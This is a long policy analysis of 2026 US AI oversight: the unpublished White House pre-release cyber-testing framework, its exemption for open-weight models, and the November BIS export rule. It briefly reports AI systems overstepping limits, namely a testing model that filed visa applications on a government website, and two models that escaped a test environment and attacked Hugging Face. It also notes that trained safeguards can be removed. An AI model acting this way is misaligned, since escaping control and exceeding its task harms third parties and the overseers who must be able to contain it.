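Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) that, according to a White House official, the administration had met its 1 August deadline and was discussing next steps. The tests, which are voluntary for developers, measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) that the White House had not disclosed the framework document, the testing metrics or when companies would begin using the framework.

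*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also declined to say who had seen the framework. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, so classification rules don't prevent the White House from publishing it.

Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that the framework would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Staff from large technology companies went over the framework with officials at the White House on 4 August.

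The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on its absence. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out. In early December, the administration announced new deadlines for AI companies under a separate agreement that Trump had published in September.

The table separates the order and official statements from press reports.

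| Question | The order and official statements | Press reports | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Developers that volunteer | The top US developers | Which developers have agreed |
| Who tests? | The NSA director sets the threshold | "US authorities" | Which agencies run the tests, and on whose computers |
| What do they measure? | Offensive cyber capabilities | The same | The tests and the threshold, which are classified |
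| How long do they have? | Up to 30 days before release to partners | A 30-day preview | Whether testers have a deadline for reporting results |
| Who chooses the trusted partners? | The developer and the government together | Officials, in July | The criteria |
| What does Commerce do? | It advised on the design | No specific role | Whether CAISI runs any of the tests |

CAISI's own agreements with five developers also allow tests before release. The NSA and CAISI might therefore test the same model separately, or CAISI might do some of the framework's testing for the agencies in charge. CAISI's work on biological and chemical risks seems to fall outside the framework, which officials have described only as a test of hacking ability.

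Other offices became more prominent in the autumn. The September request about British testers came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", as Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Commerce kept its export powers but led neither the framework nor the task force.

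### The companies involved

There is no public list of the developers that agreed to the framework. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to Constantin, but doing so doesn't commit them to submit their models.

On 29 September, Trump published a second document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which makes it easy to overstate what companies agreed to. It is a set of voluntary safety commitments signed by six companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI.

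| Company | Known CAISI agreement | Reportedly saw a draft of the framework | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not named | No |
| Meta | No | Not named | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Not named | Yes |

The accord is public and not binding. On 3 December, the task force's chairs and company representatives set deadlines for four of its central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes a Semafor report. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

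A company that signed the accord has not necessarily agreed to give the NSA a model before release. Microsoft, which did not sign, may still take part in the framework.

### How the government chose early users

Until the summer, developers decided who could use their most capable models first. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies got access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The same week, the White House launched a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities.

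A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve AI releases by private companies. That could be true even if officials were choosing the early users, because a developer might need the government's agreement on who gets early access but not on the public release.

The division of responsibility was unclear, for example, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios reported that the government had approved these companies, which implies that officials could have vetoed them. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it chose the partners and told officials who they were.

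These events came before the administration finished the framework. The order says that developers and the government choose partners together, but it does not explain what happens if they disagree. The framework may explain this, but its text is unpublished.

### The September releases

On 22 September, 52 days after the deadline for the framework, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI the new models until US authorities had tested them. The request suggests that the government wanted to test all three, but it is not evidence that the NSA had classed any of them as a covered frontier model.

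The order's 30-day period ends on the day a developer shares a model with trusted partners. If Anthropic and OpenAI released their models directly to the public, US testers would have needed access by 23 August to get the full 30 days. If the companies first shared the models with partners for two weeks, testers would have needed access by 9 August, about a week after officials finished the framework. Kelly doesn't say when US testers received the models or what they found.

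Politico reported the request on 24 September, when the models were already public. If US officials had finished their tests before the launch, the review could have worked as the order intended. If they were still testing, the developers released the models before the government had its results, which would be hard to reconcile with the claim that companies needed government approval.

The government's influence on GPT-5.6 is much clearer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June that the company had planned an "open access launch" but was limiting it at the government's request.

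### US tests before British ones

Politico's sources said the request to Anthropic and OpenAI came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

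American agencies might want time to repair their own systems before anyone abroad, even an allied government's intelligence service, could learn about the flaws a model had found. The same reasoning was behind early access for trusted partners.

The argument is strong for an unreleased model but much weaker for one already on sale. From 22 September, a British hacker could presumably use the public version of Opus 5.5. AISI could use it too, but it would have lost the chance to report problems before the launch. It might also have had no access to a version without safeguards.

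The delay could also have left American users less protected. OpenAI and Anthropic had credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities in their 2026 models, so keeping a model from AISI means fewer people look for such problems before release. Testing in sequence also takes longer, which would tempt a company in a hurry to skip the British tests. If US agencies use their full 30 days and AISI then needs two weeks, the developer waits 44 days, compared with 30 if both test at once.

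Kelly describes the September launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. OpenAI's new models were also reportedly unavailable to the institute. Neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared, so it is unclear whether they formally agreed to the White House's terms or had not shared the models yet.

According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

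By that account, the administration had stopped asking developers to withhold models from AISI, though developers did not have to share any. It was also unclear whether the framework has a rule on the subject. The official had described testing in the United States first as a standing policy, which suggests that the policy did not depend on the framework. But two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner still listed sharing models with foreign governments as an open question.

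### Reasons for secrecy and objections to it

The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to them and attackers could learn from them. But it could publish how a developer applies for review, how long an answer takes and who can see the model without revealing the tests. Officials may not have published these details because they were still working them out with companies, since they said in August that talks on next steps were under way. That explanation became less convincing by mid-October, ten weeks after the White House had called the framework final.

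More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported the letter. Officials had shown the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The organisations argued that this gives the biggest developers an advantage because everyone else has to guess the rules.

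A start-up with 40 employees might develop a coding model that turns out to be good at finding software flaws. The framework reportedly focuses on the top developers, so it may not cover the model. The order lets the start-up ask whether it does, but the start-up wouldn't know how long an answer might take or what security terms would apply. OpenAI's lawyers had read the framework and could plan a release around it. The start-up's disadvantage may be small while only a few large companies make models this capable, but it will grow as others catch up.

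In October, two Democratic senators asked the administration about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). Consulting the companies was sensible, because officials needed to know what developers could provide. In ordinary rulemaking, though, an agency publishes its proposal so that competitors and the public can comment too.

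Secrecy could also hide favouritism. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives two hypothetical examples. In one, officials choose the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but exclude its Democratic counterpart. In the other, the president holds back one company's model while a competitor in which his family has invested goes ahead. The article argues that outsiders could not find out if either happened.

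The order left questions about access to model weights to the framework, and because the framework is unpublished, the public doesn't know whether or how it answers them. If an agency does receive weights, the framework probably contains the rules on who guards the copy and when they must delete it. The government could publish such rules without revealing where the copy is or how the agency protects it. Outside security experts could then judge whether the government's standard is at least as strict as the one BIS set for weights stored abroad in its unenforced 2025 rule.

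### Whether the framework is a licence in practice

A licence requirement normally makes an activity illegal without permission, which an authority can refuse. The June order creates neither condition. It expressly rules out using its review provisions to require a licence, and a developer that declines a review does not violate those provisions. Critics argue that government pressure has the same effect as a licence requirement.

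On 26 June, before the framework existed, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued that the order had set up an involuntary approval system and called it voluntary. Three days later, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reached a similar conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). He wrote that people had wondered since 12 June whether Anthropic was a special case, and that the limits on GPT-5.6 showed that it was not.

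The Center for American Progress extends the argument to the August framework. It accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that three together did: the export order against Anthropic, the limits on GPT-5.6, and "the green light" for that model's broad launch, which Axios reported on 8 July.

The limited launch of GPT-5.6 is strong evidence that OpenAI was not choosing freely in the usual sense. Altman introduced it with the words "Bad news", so the company evidently would have preferred to release the model to everyone. OpenAI did consent, and the White House denies that it approves releases, but the company agreed to the request two weeks after seeing a competitor forced to shut down its best models.

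OpenAI might have agreed without the threat, since it had already thought it might have to stagger the release. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview on its own initiative in April. Developers have their own reasons to be careful with a model that is good at hacking, including damage to their reputation if someone uses it in a serious attack.

The think tank also calls the export order a "stark contradiction" of the June order's clause against mandatory licensing. That is a fair political criticism, because the administration had just promised a voluntary system. It is weaker as a legal criticism, because the clause limits only the June order's own review provisions, and Commerce acted under the export control law. The clause therefore gives developers little protection.

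In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, warned developers against skipping the order's process. His warning makes the secrecy harder to defend, because BIS might restrict the exports of a developer that hasn't followed the process, and a developer can't easily tell whether it has followed a process it isn't allowed to read.

Still, an export restriction is narrower than a ban on release. It applies to foreign persons, so a developer that sells only to verified American customers could continue. Its use against remote access is also legally doubtful. But the restriction can come close to a ban for a company that can't check its customers' citizenship, as Anthropic found in June.

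The description "licence in practice" therefore fits GPT-5.6 well. It is less clear that it fits the September models, because the public accounts do not show whether the companies waited for the government's agreement. A clearer test would be how BIS responded if a developer refused the review and released a covered model anyway.

The Center for American Progress objects that the president holds power over releases without rules from Congress, public disclosure or review by a court. It does not oppose all government power over releases, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

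### Models that developers keep for internal use

Because the 30-day period depends on a planned release, the review can miss a model that only the company's own staff and software use.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its testing models had submitted visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that Anthropic told the department on 8 October. The department had not processed any of the applications, and the model had not compromised the department's systems.

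The harm was small, but the model had affected a government office while Anthropic was still testing it. Anthropic told the department about the August applications between five and ten weeks later. A review before release could easily have come too late.

The framework's cyber tests might also have missed the problem even if they had come earlier. Filling in a public web form takes no hacking skill, so a model could score far below the NSA's threshold and still do it. Finding such behaviour requires testing whether a model stays within its assigned task.

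On 9 October, the new task force announced that AI companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The duty does not depend on a planned release, so it could cover models that a company uses only internally. But according to Aydogan, the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The government also learns about a problem only after it has happened and the company has noticed it.

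At a panel on AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious cases and "greater visibility into internal deployments". The outside auditors that companies promised under the September accord could provide some of that visibility if they are allowed to examine unreleased models. However, the accord is not binding, and the auditors would work for the companies they audit.

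Commerce's export powers can affect only part of a developer's internal use. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American ones, from using the two models. To send such a letter about an unreleased model, BIS would have to know that the model exists. The reporting duty in Biden's revoked 2023 order would have helped, because it covered large training runs whether or not the developer planned a release.

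## The exemption for open-weight models

The August framework for reviewing AI models before release reportedly exempts open-weight models made by American companies. Officials told industry staff this at the White House on 4 August, and said they might add open models later. In mid-October, outsiders still could not tell exactly which models the framework covered. The exemption spares American developers a delay that their Chinese competitors do not face. But the government may not see an open model before its release, the only time when a bad test result could still keep the weights from spreading.

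### What the framework reportedly says

The most detailed account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on several people briefed on the White House meetings. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Under a separate clause, the framework should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

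The exemption comes from the definition. The separate clause protects only models that are already public, so by itself it would have allowed a review before a model became public. The June executive order defined a covered model by its cyber capabilities alone and did not distinguish between open and closed models.

The definition is hard to apply when a developer offers a model as a service and publishes the weights later. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way in July, planning to publish the weights within 11 days. An American model released on the same schedule would be closed until its weights were published, and it is unclear whether the framework would cover it.

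Axios also reported that models under review would be kept in high-security storage during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Storing a model means storing its weights, so the framework seems to address their protection at least in part. Axios did not say whether the government or the developer would store them.

The exemption may be temporary. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials said on 4 August they were considering adding open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities. As of 13 October, according to Conner, there was still no public answer to the question of which models the framework covers.

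None of these accounts quotes an official explaining the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models after the recent attention to Chinese ones. Lobbying may also have contributed. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the framework meetings. Mitchell does not report what they discussed.

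### The case for the exemption

The administration had supported open models for at least a year. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan backed open-source development, according to TBPN Digest's *White House releases AI action plan shifting from safety-first to growth* (2025). In July 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters that the president's vision required "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem". Semafor took this as a sign that the administration wanted to help American open-model companies, which feared losing ground to China.

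Competition is probably the best argument for the exemption. A voluntary American review cannot reach Chinese developers, so covering open models would delay only the American ones. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." (Qwen is Alibaba's model series.) A month's delay can matter in this market. Kimi K3 came out 30 days after GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open model until then.

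Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese companies. American businesses can use Chinese open models as freely as before. But reviewing American open models would not have changed that, and the government has other ways to restrict Chinese ones. According to Axios, the administration considered an order in 2025 that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

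Commerce also considered adding Chinese developers to BIS's Entity List of organisations that generally need a licence to receive items subject to the export regulations. The list mainly restricts what people may send to a company, so it is poorly suited to controlling weights that Americans download from a listed company.

Open models also give their users more control. PYMNTS notes that banks, retailers and software companies like being able to customise them and run them privately, which helps them manage costs and decide where their data is stored. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, saying that industries across the economy benefited from them, including through lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

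Defenders against cyberattacks use open models too. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the models between 9 and 13 July. The Decoder reports that the company used open-weight models to fend off the attack. A closed model's filters can block a defender's questions about attack code because an attacker might ask the same ones. A company that runs an open-weight model itself does not have this problem.

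These benefits are a better argument against banning open models than against reviewing them, since a review would delay a release by about a month. But developers fear that a review would lead to restrictions. Lambert (2026) warned in July, in *6 months to live for open models*, that government action could make open models "a permanent second class citizen". He took the threat more seriously than earlier ones because officials had already acted against closed models. OpenAI could satisfy the government in June by limiting GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, but a developer can't restrict its weights this way and still make an open release.

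### How far open models trail closed ones

Supporters of the exemption can also argue that open models are less capable than the closed ones the government already reviews. The latest measurement, published on 16 October 2026 in *Open-weight models* by the research group Epoch AI, puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities.

| Measured by | Published | Field | Gap |
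|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | June 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's estimates for two Chinese models were similar, at about eight months overall for DeepSeek V4 Pro and four months in cyber for GLM-5.2.

AISI measured the gap by comparing each open model's release date with those of closed models that performed about as well. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Open models were somewhat further behind on long attacks against simulated networks.

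Measurements differ on whether open models are catching up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap in cyber capability had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap in general capability had widened slightly since October 2025. That gap averaged eight points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

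A gap of six or seven months gives the government a short warning. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. If that gap holds, an open model with similar hacking abilities would have been due between early October and early November. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance on earlier closed models.

Epoch's recent work suggests that open models are already useful for some serious attacks. In a report of 29 October, its researchers describe using GLM 5.3, a later model in Z.ai's series, to turn security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each, and each needed only one click from the victim. This is easier than attacking through an unknown flaw, because a published fix strongly hints at where the flaw is.

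### How well built-in safeguards hold up

The main argument against the exemption is that developers cannot take back published weights. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at publication, but he thinks export controls can still work if applied at the right points. After publication, the only safeguards that every copy starts with are those trained into the weights.

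Government tests in 2026 found that trained safeguards are unreliable even when nobody tampers with them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but none of the ten attack-development tasks it worked on as an agent. Ten tasks are a small sample, and a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time. But TechInformed reports a similar result for Kimi K3: AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Both results probably understate the problem, because an attacker could train the models to stop refusing, which the testers did not do.

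Developers can try to make safeguards last longer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model contains less harmful knowledge for anyone to recover. This is more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer can omit papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful chatbot. But Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which a developer could hardly remove and still sell a good programming assistant.

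### A flaw found a week after release

If a researcher finds, a week after a model's release, that a certain kind of prompt makes it carry out complete attacks on hospital networks, the remedies depend on whether the model is closed or open.

| Remedy | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Block the dangerous prompts | The developer adds a filter for all users | Companies that host the model can add filters, but people with private copies can leave them out |
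| Retrain the model | The developer replaces it for everyone | The developer publishes a new version, but attackers can keep the old one |
| Stop a suspected attacker | The developer closes the account | A hosting company can close an account, but nobody can disable a private copy |
| Withdraw the model | The developer switches it off | Websites delete the file, but earlier downloads remain |
| Look for past attacks | The developer searches any records it has kept | Hosting companies may have records, but private use leaves none with the developer |
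| Restrict it through export controls | BIS can require a licence, though its power over remote access is disputed | BIS has little to restrict, because published weights are generally outside the regulations |
| Protect the hospitals | Officials warn them and help repair their systems | The same |

In June, Anthropic used two of the remedies available for closed models when it switched off Fable 5 and later added a filter. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, anyone who had downloaded it could have ignored both.

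A very large open model is a little easier to contain because few people can run it at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Many people will use a hosting company, which could add a filter or drop the model. Moonshot's licence requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, which might give Moonshot some influence over them. But these conditions do not apply to purely internal use, according to TechInformed. A foreign intelligence service can also afford its own computers and ignore the licence.

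The comparison is less one-sided for flaws that mainly harm a model's own users. If a model follows malicious instructions hidden in web pages, a bank that runs it wants the flaw fixed, and the bank can install a new version or fix its own copy without waiting for the developer. The bank is also safe from a sudden shutdown like Fable 5's.

Therefore, only a review before release can stop attackers from getting a model with dangerous capabilities. It would not guarantee this, because under the June order officials could only ask the developer to keep the weights private.

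CAISI could still test an open model early under its own agreements with developers. But neither Nvidia nor Meta has a publicly known agreement with CAISI, and Fortune (2026) reported that even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models under the framework.

### When the exemption would stop making sense

The exemption probably makes little difference while American open models are well behind the best closed ones. The reported definition covers only models with state-of-the-art capabilities, so most open models would fall outside the framework anyway. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the best open models were largely Chinese ones, which the voluntary review would not cover.

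Officials have reportedly set the exemption's limit at frontier-level capability. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, likewise says that exempt models may face review if they make a breakthrough in capability. But the frontier keeps moving, so an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview might be months behind the best closed models and never count as state-of-the-art. It would still have the abilities that alarmed the government in April, and anyone could run it without safeguards.

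A fixed threshold would avoid this problem. The NSA already has to set one for cyber capabilities under the June order, and officials could apply it to every American model whose developer takes part. An open model would then become eligible for review when it passed the level at which the government first thought a closed model needed review, regardless of how much closed models had improved since.

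Defenders of the exemption can reply that six months is a long time in computer security. Trusted partners get the best closed models early, so they can find and repair flaws before open models can exploit them. By the time an open model reaches Mythos Preview's level, those abilities may be much less dangerous than they were in April. This argument depends on how quickly people install repairs. Almost all the flaws Mythos Preview found were still unpatched in April, and Epoch's Firefox experiment showed that attackers can exploit the delay before a fix reaches users. Rural hospitals and small utilities will probably take longer than a browser company to deploy fixes.

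They can also reply that reviewing American models achieves little if a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one. This follows NTIA's marginal-risk test, which counts a release as a risk only to the extent that it adds to what people can already do. It is a good reason to exempt an American model that only matches the best Chinese open model, but not one that is clearly better. The administration's policy of promoting American open models is meant to produce clearly better ones.

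## The November 2026 export rule and the end of the weight control

The August framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, and Commerce's control list has had no entry for closed models' weights since 19 November 2026. A BIS interim final rule that took effect that day (RIN 0694-AK50, 91 FR 74970) repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its licence requirement for weights. Most of the new rule concerns advanced chips. It requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for chips going to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Developers can now send closed weights to most foreign recipients without a licence, though BIS can still intervene in particular cases.

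### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company receives them in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026. But the requirement did not cover companies that only rented chips. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

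A data centre in Singapore could therefore buy American chips and rent them to a Chinese AI developer. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of doing this.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a new section 744.24 to the regulations. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows a data centre will use them to give "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides applications case by case.

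"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance* (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the threshold is about 750 H100s. BIS counts the chips in several data centres together if the operator has linked them to work as a unit.

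Suppose a data-centre company in Japan orders 2,000 of these chips and plans to rent 1,000 to an AI developer in Shenzhen. An exporter that knows of the plan needs a licence, although it could ordinarily send the chips to Japan without one. If the Japanese company bought the chips for local customers and signs up the Shenzhen developer a year later, it needs the licence itself. It doesn't need one to rent the developer only 500 chips, if it has no other customers of this kind.

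Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rental arrangements were legal could be challenged.

### The five countries

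The AI Diffusion Rule had required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. BIS narrowed this to its older list of countries plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement for these five additions does not apply to chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips.

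Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Another part of the rule makes it harder for some foreign chip designers to have advanced chips made without a licence.

BIS skipped the usual consultation before the 132-page rule took effect, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Commerce may not have led the work. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, under an executive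 order.)

### The repeal

In the rule, BIS "formally rescinds the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule". BIS lists the worldwide chip licence and "other regulatory changes" that the earlier rule made. One of those changes was the addition of ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, and Morrison Foerster confirms that BIS removed it.

According to the firm, BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. One is a licence exception connected with manufacturing advanced computing items, and the other extends US jurisdiction over certain foreign-made chips and servers to every destination. Neither part controls weights, and BIS created no new entry to replace 4E091.

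Commerce repealed the AI Diffusion Rule 18 months after announcing that it would, removing the requirement that GAO had found still in effect in May 2026. BIS's summary presents the repeal as a formality, because BIS had never enforced the rule, and gives no separate reason for dropping the control on weights. BIS had introduced that control to stop foreign buyers from evading the chip controls by obtaining a finished model, and the repeal does not reduce that risk.

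### Sending closed weights abroad

Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR if they are in the United States or of US origin. Without their own entry on the control list, they are ordinarily EAR99, the label for unlisted items, unless another entry covers them. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most places without a licence. The table shows how these general rules apply to closed weights above the old threshold of 10^26 training operations.

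| Transfer | January 2025 rule as written | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A US developer copies weights to its own data centre in Germany | No licence if the storage meets the security conditions | No licence, and no security conditions |
| A US developer sends weights to a company in India | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | Generally no licence |
| A US developer sends weights to an ordinary company in China | Licence needed | Generally no licence |
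| A US developer sends weights to a company on BIS's Entity List | Licence needed | Licence usually needed |
| A US developer sends weights that it knows are for Chinese military intelligence | Licence needed | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| A French developer sends weights it trained in Paris on US-controlled chips to India | Licence needed | Generally no licence |

The result in the third row is odd because a data centre in Japan needs a licence to rent 1,000 advanced chips to a Chinese company, but an American developer could generally give that company the weights of a frontier model without one. No leading American developer is likely to do this voluntarily, but a smaller company in financial difficulty might be more willing to sell.

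BIS could stop such a sale if it found out in time. It can send the developer an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic in June, and a letter about a transfer of weights would have a stronger legal basis because a file would leave the country. It can also add the buyer to the Entity List. Embargoes on countries such as Cuba and Iran still apply, as do the controls on items for weapons of mass destruction.

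These powers have gaps. A developer doesn't have to notify BIS before an export that needs no licence, so officials may find out too late to prevent it. The Entity List usually covers only the companies it names. BIS wrote a rule to extend the restrictions to those companies' affiliates, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps that rule on hold until 10 January 2027. An unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company could therefore receive an export lawfully.

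BIS could also restore a general control on weights quickly. In the same notice, it cites a provision of ECRA that lets it issue a final rule without prior notice and comment. Such a rule could revive 4E091 or use a different threshold, such as one based on test results. The rule could be limited to transfers of the weights, so BIS would not have to settle whether remote access is an export.

### Two ways to control remote use

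The November rule and the June order against Anthropic both restricted what foreigners could do over a network, but on different legal theories.

| | June order | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled item | Two AI models | Advanced chips, servers and related items |
| What needs a licence | Giving a foreign person access to the models | Sending the chips abroad or changing their use there |
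| Who has to apply | Anthropic | The exporter or the foreign data centre |
| Whose use is restricted | Any foreign person's | That of companies based in China, Macau and other embargoed countries |
| Minimum amount of use | None | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Form | A letter to one company | A published rule with a comment period |

In June, Commerce had to treat a model's use as an export of the model. BIS avoided this in November by requiring a licence for the chips, which do leave the United States. The planned remote use is only the reason the chips need a licence, just as a buyer's weapons programme can be the reason for controlling a machine tool.

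BIS can also use this method after the chips have arrived, because the EAR counts a change of end use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. BIS can therefore require a licence when a data centre switches its chips to a Chinese customer, even though nobody moves them. This is a more familiar use of the regulations than the June order. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

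But the method works only if the chips are abroad. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, nobody has exported them, so the new requirement does not apply. The rule also gives BIS no way to stop someone in Paris from using a model that runs in Virginia, the kind of use Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), which would amend ECRA to cover a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, including the internet. Foreign entities would need a licence from BIS for remote access to controlled items, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

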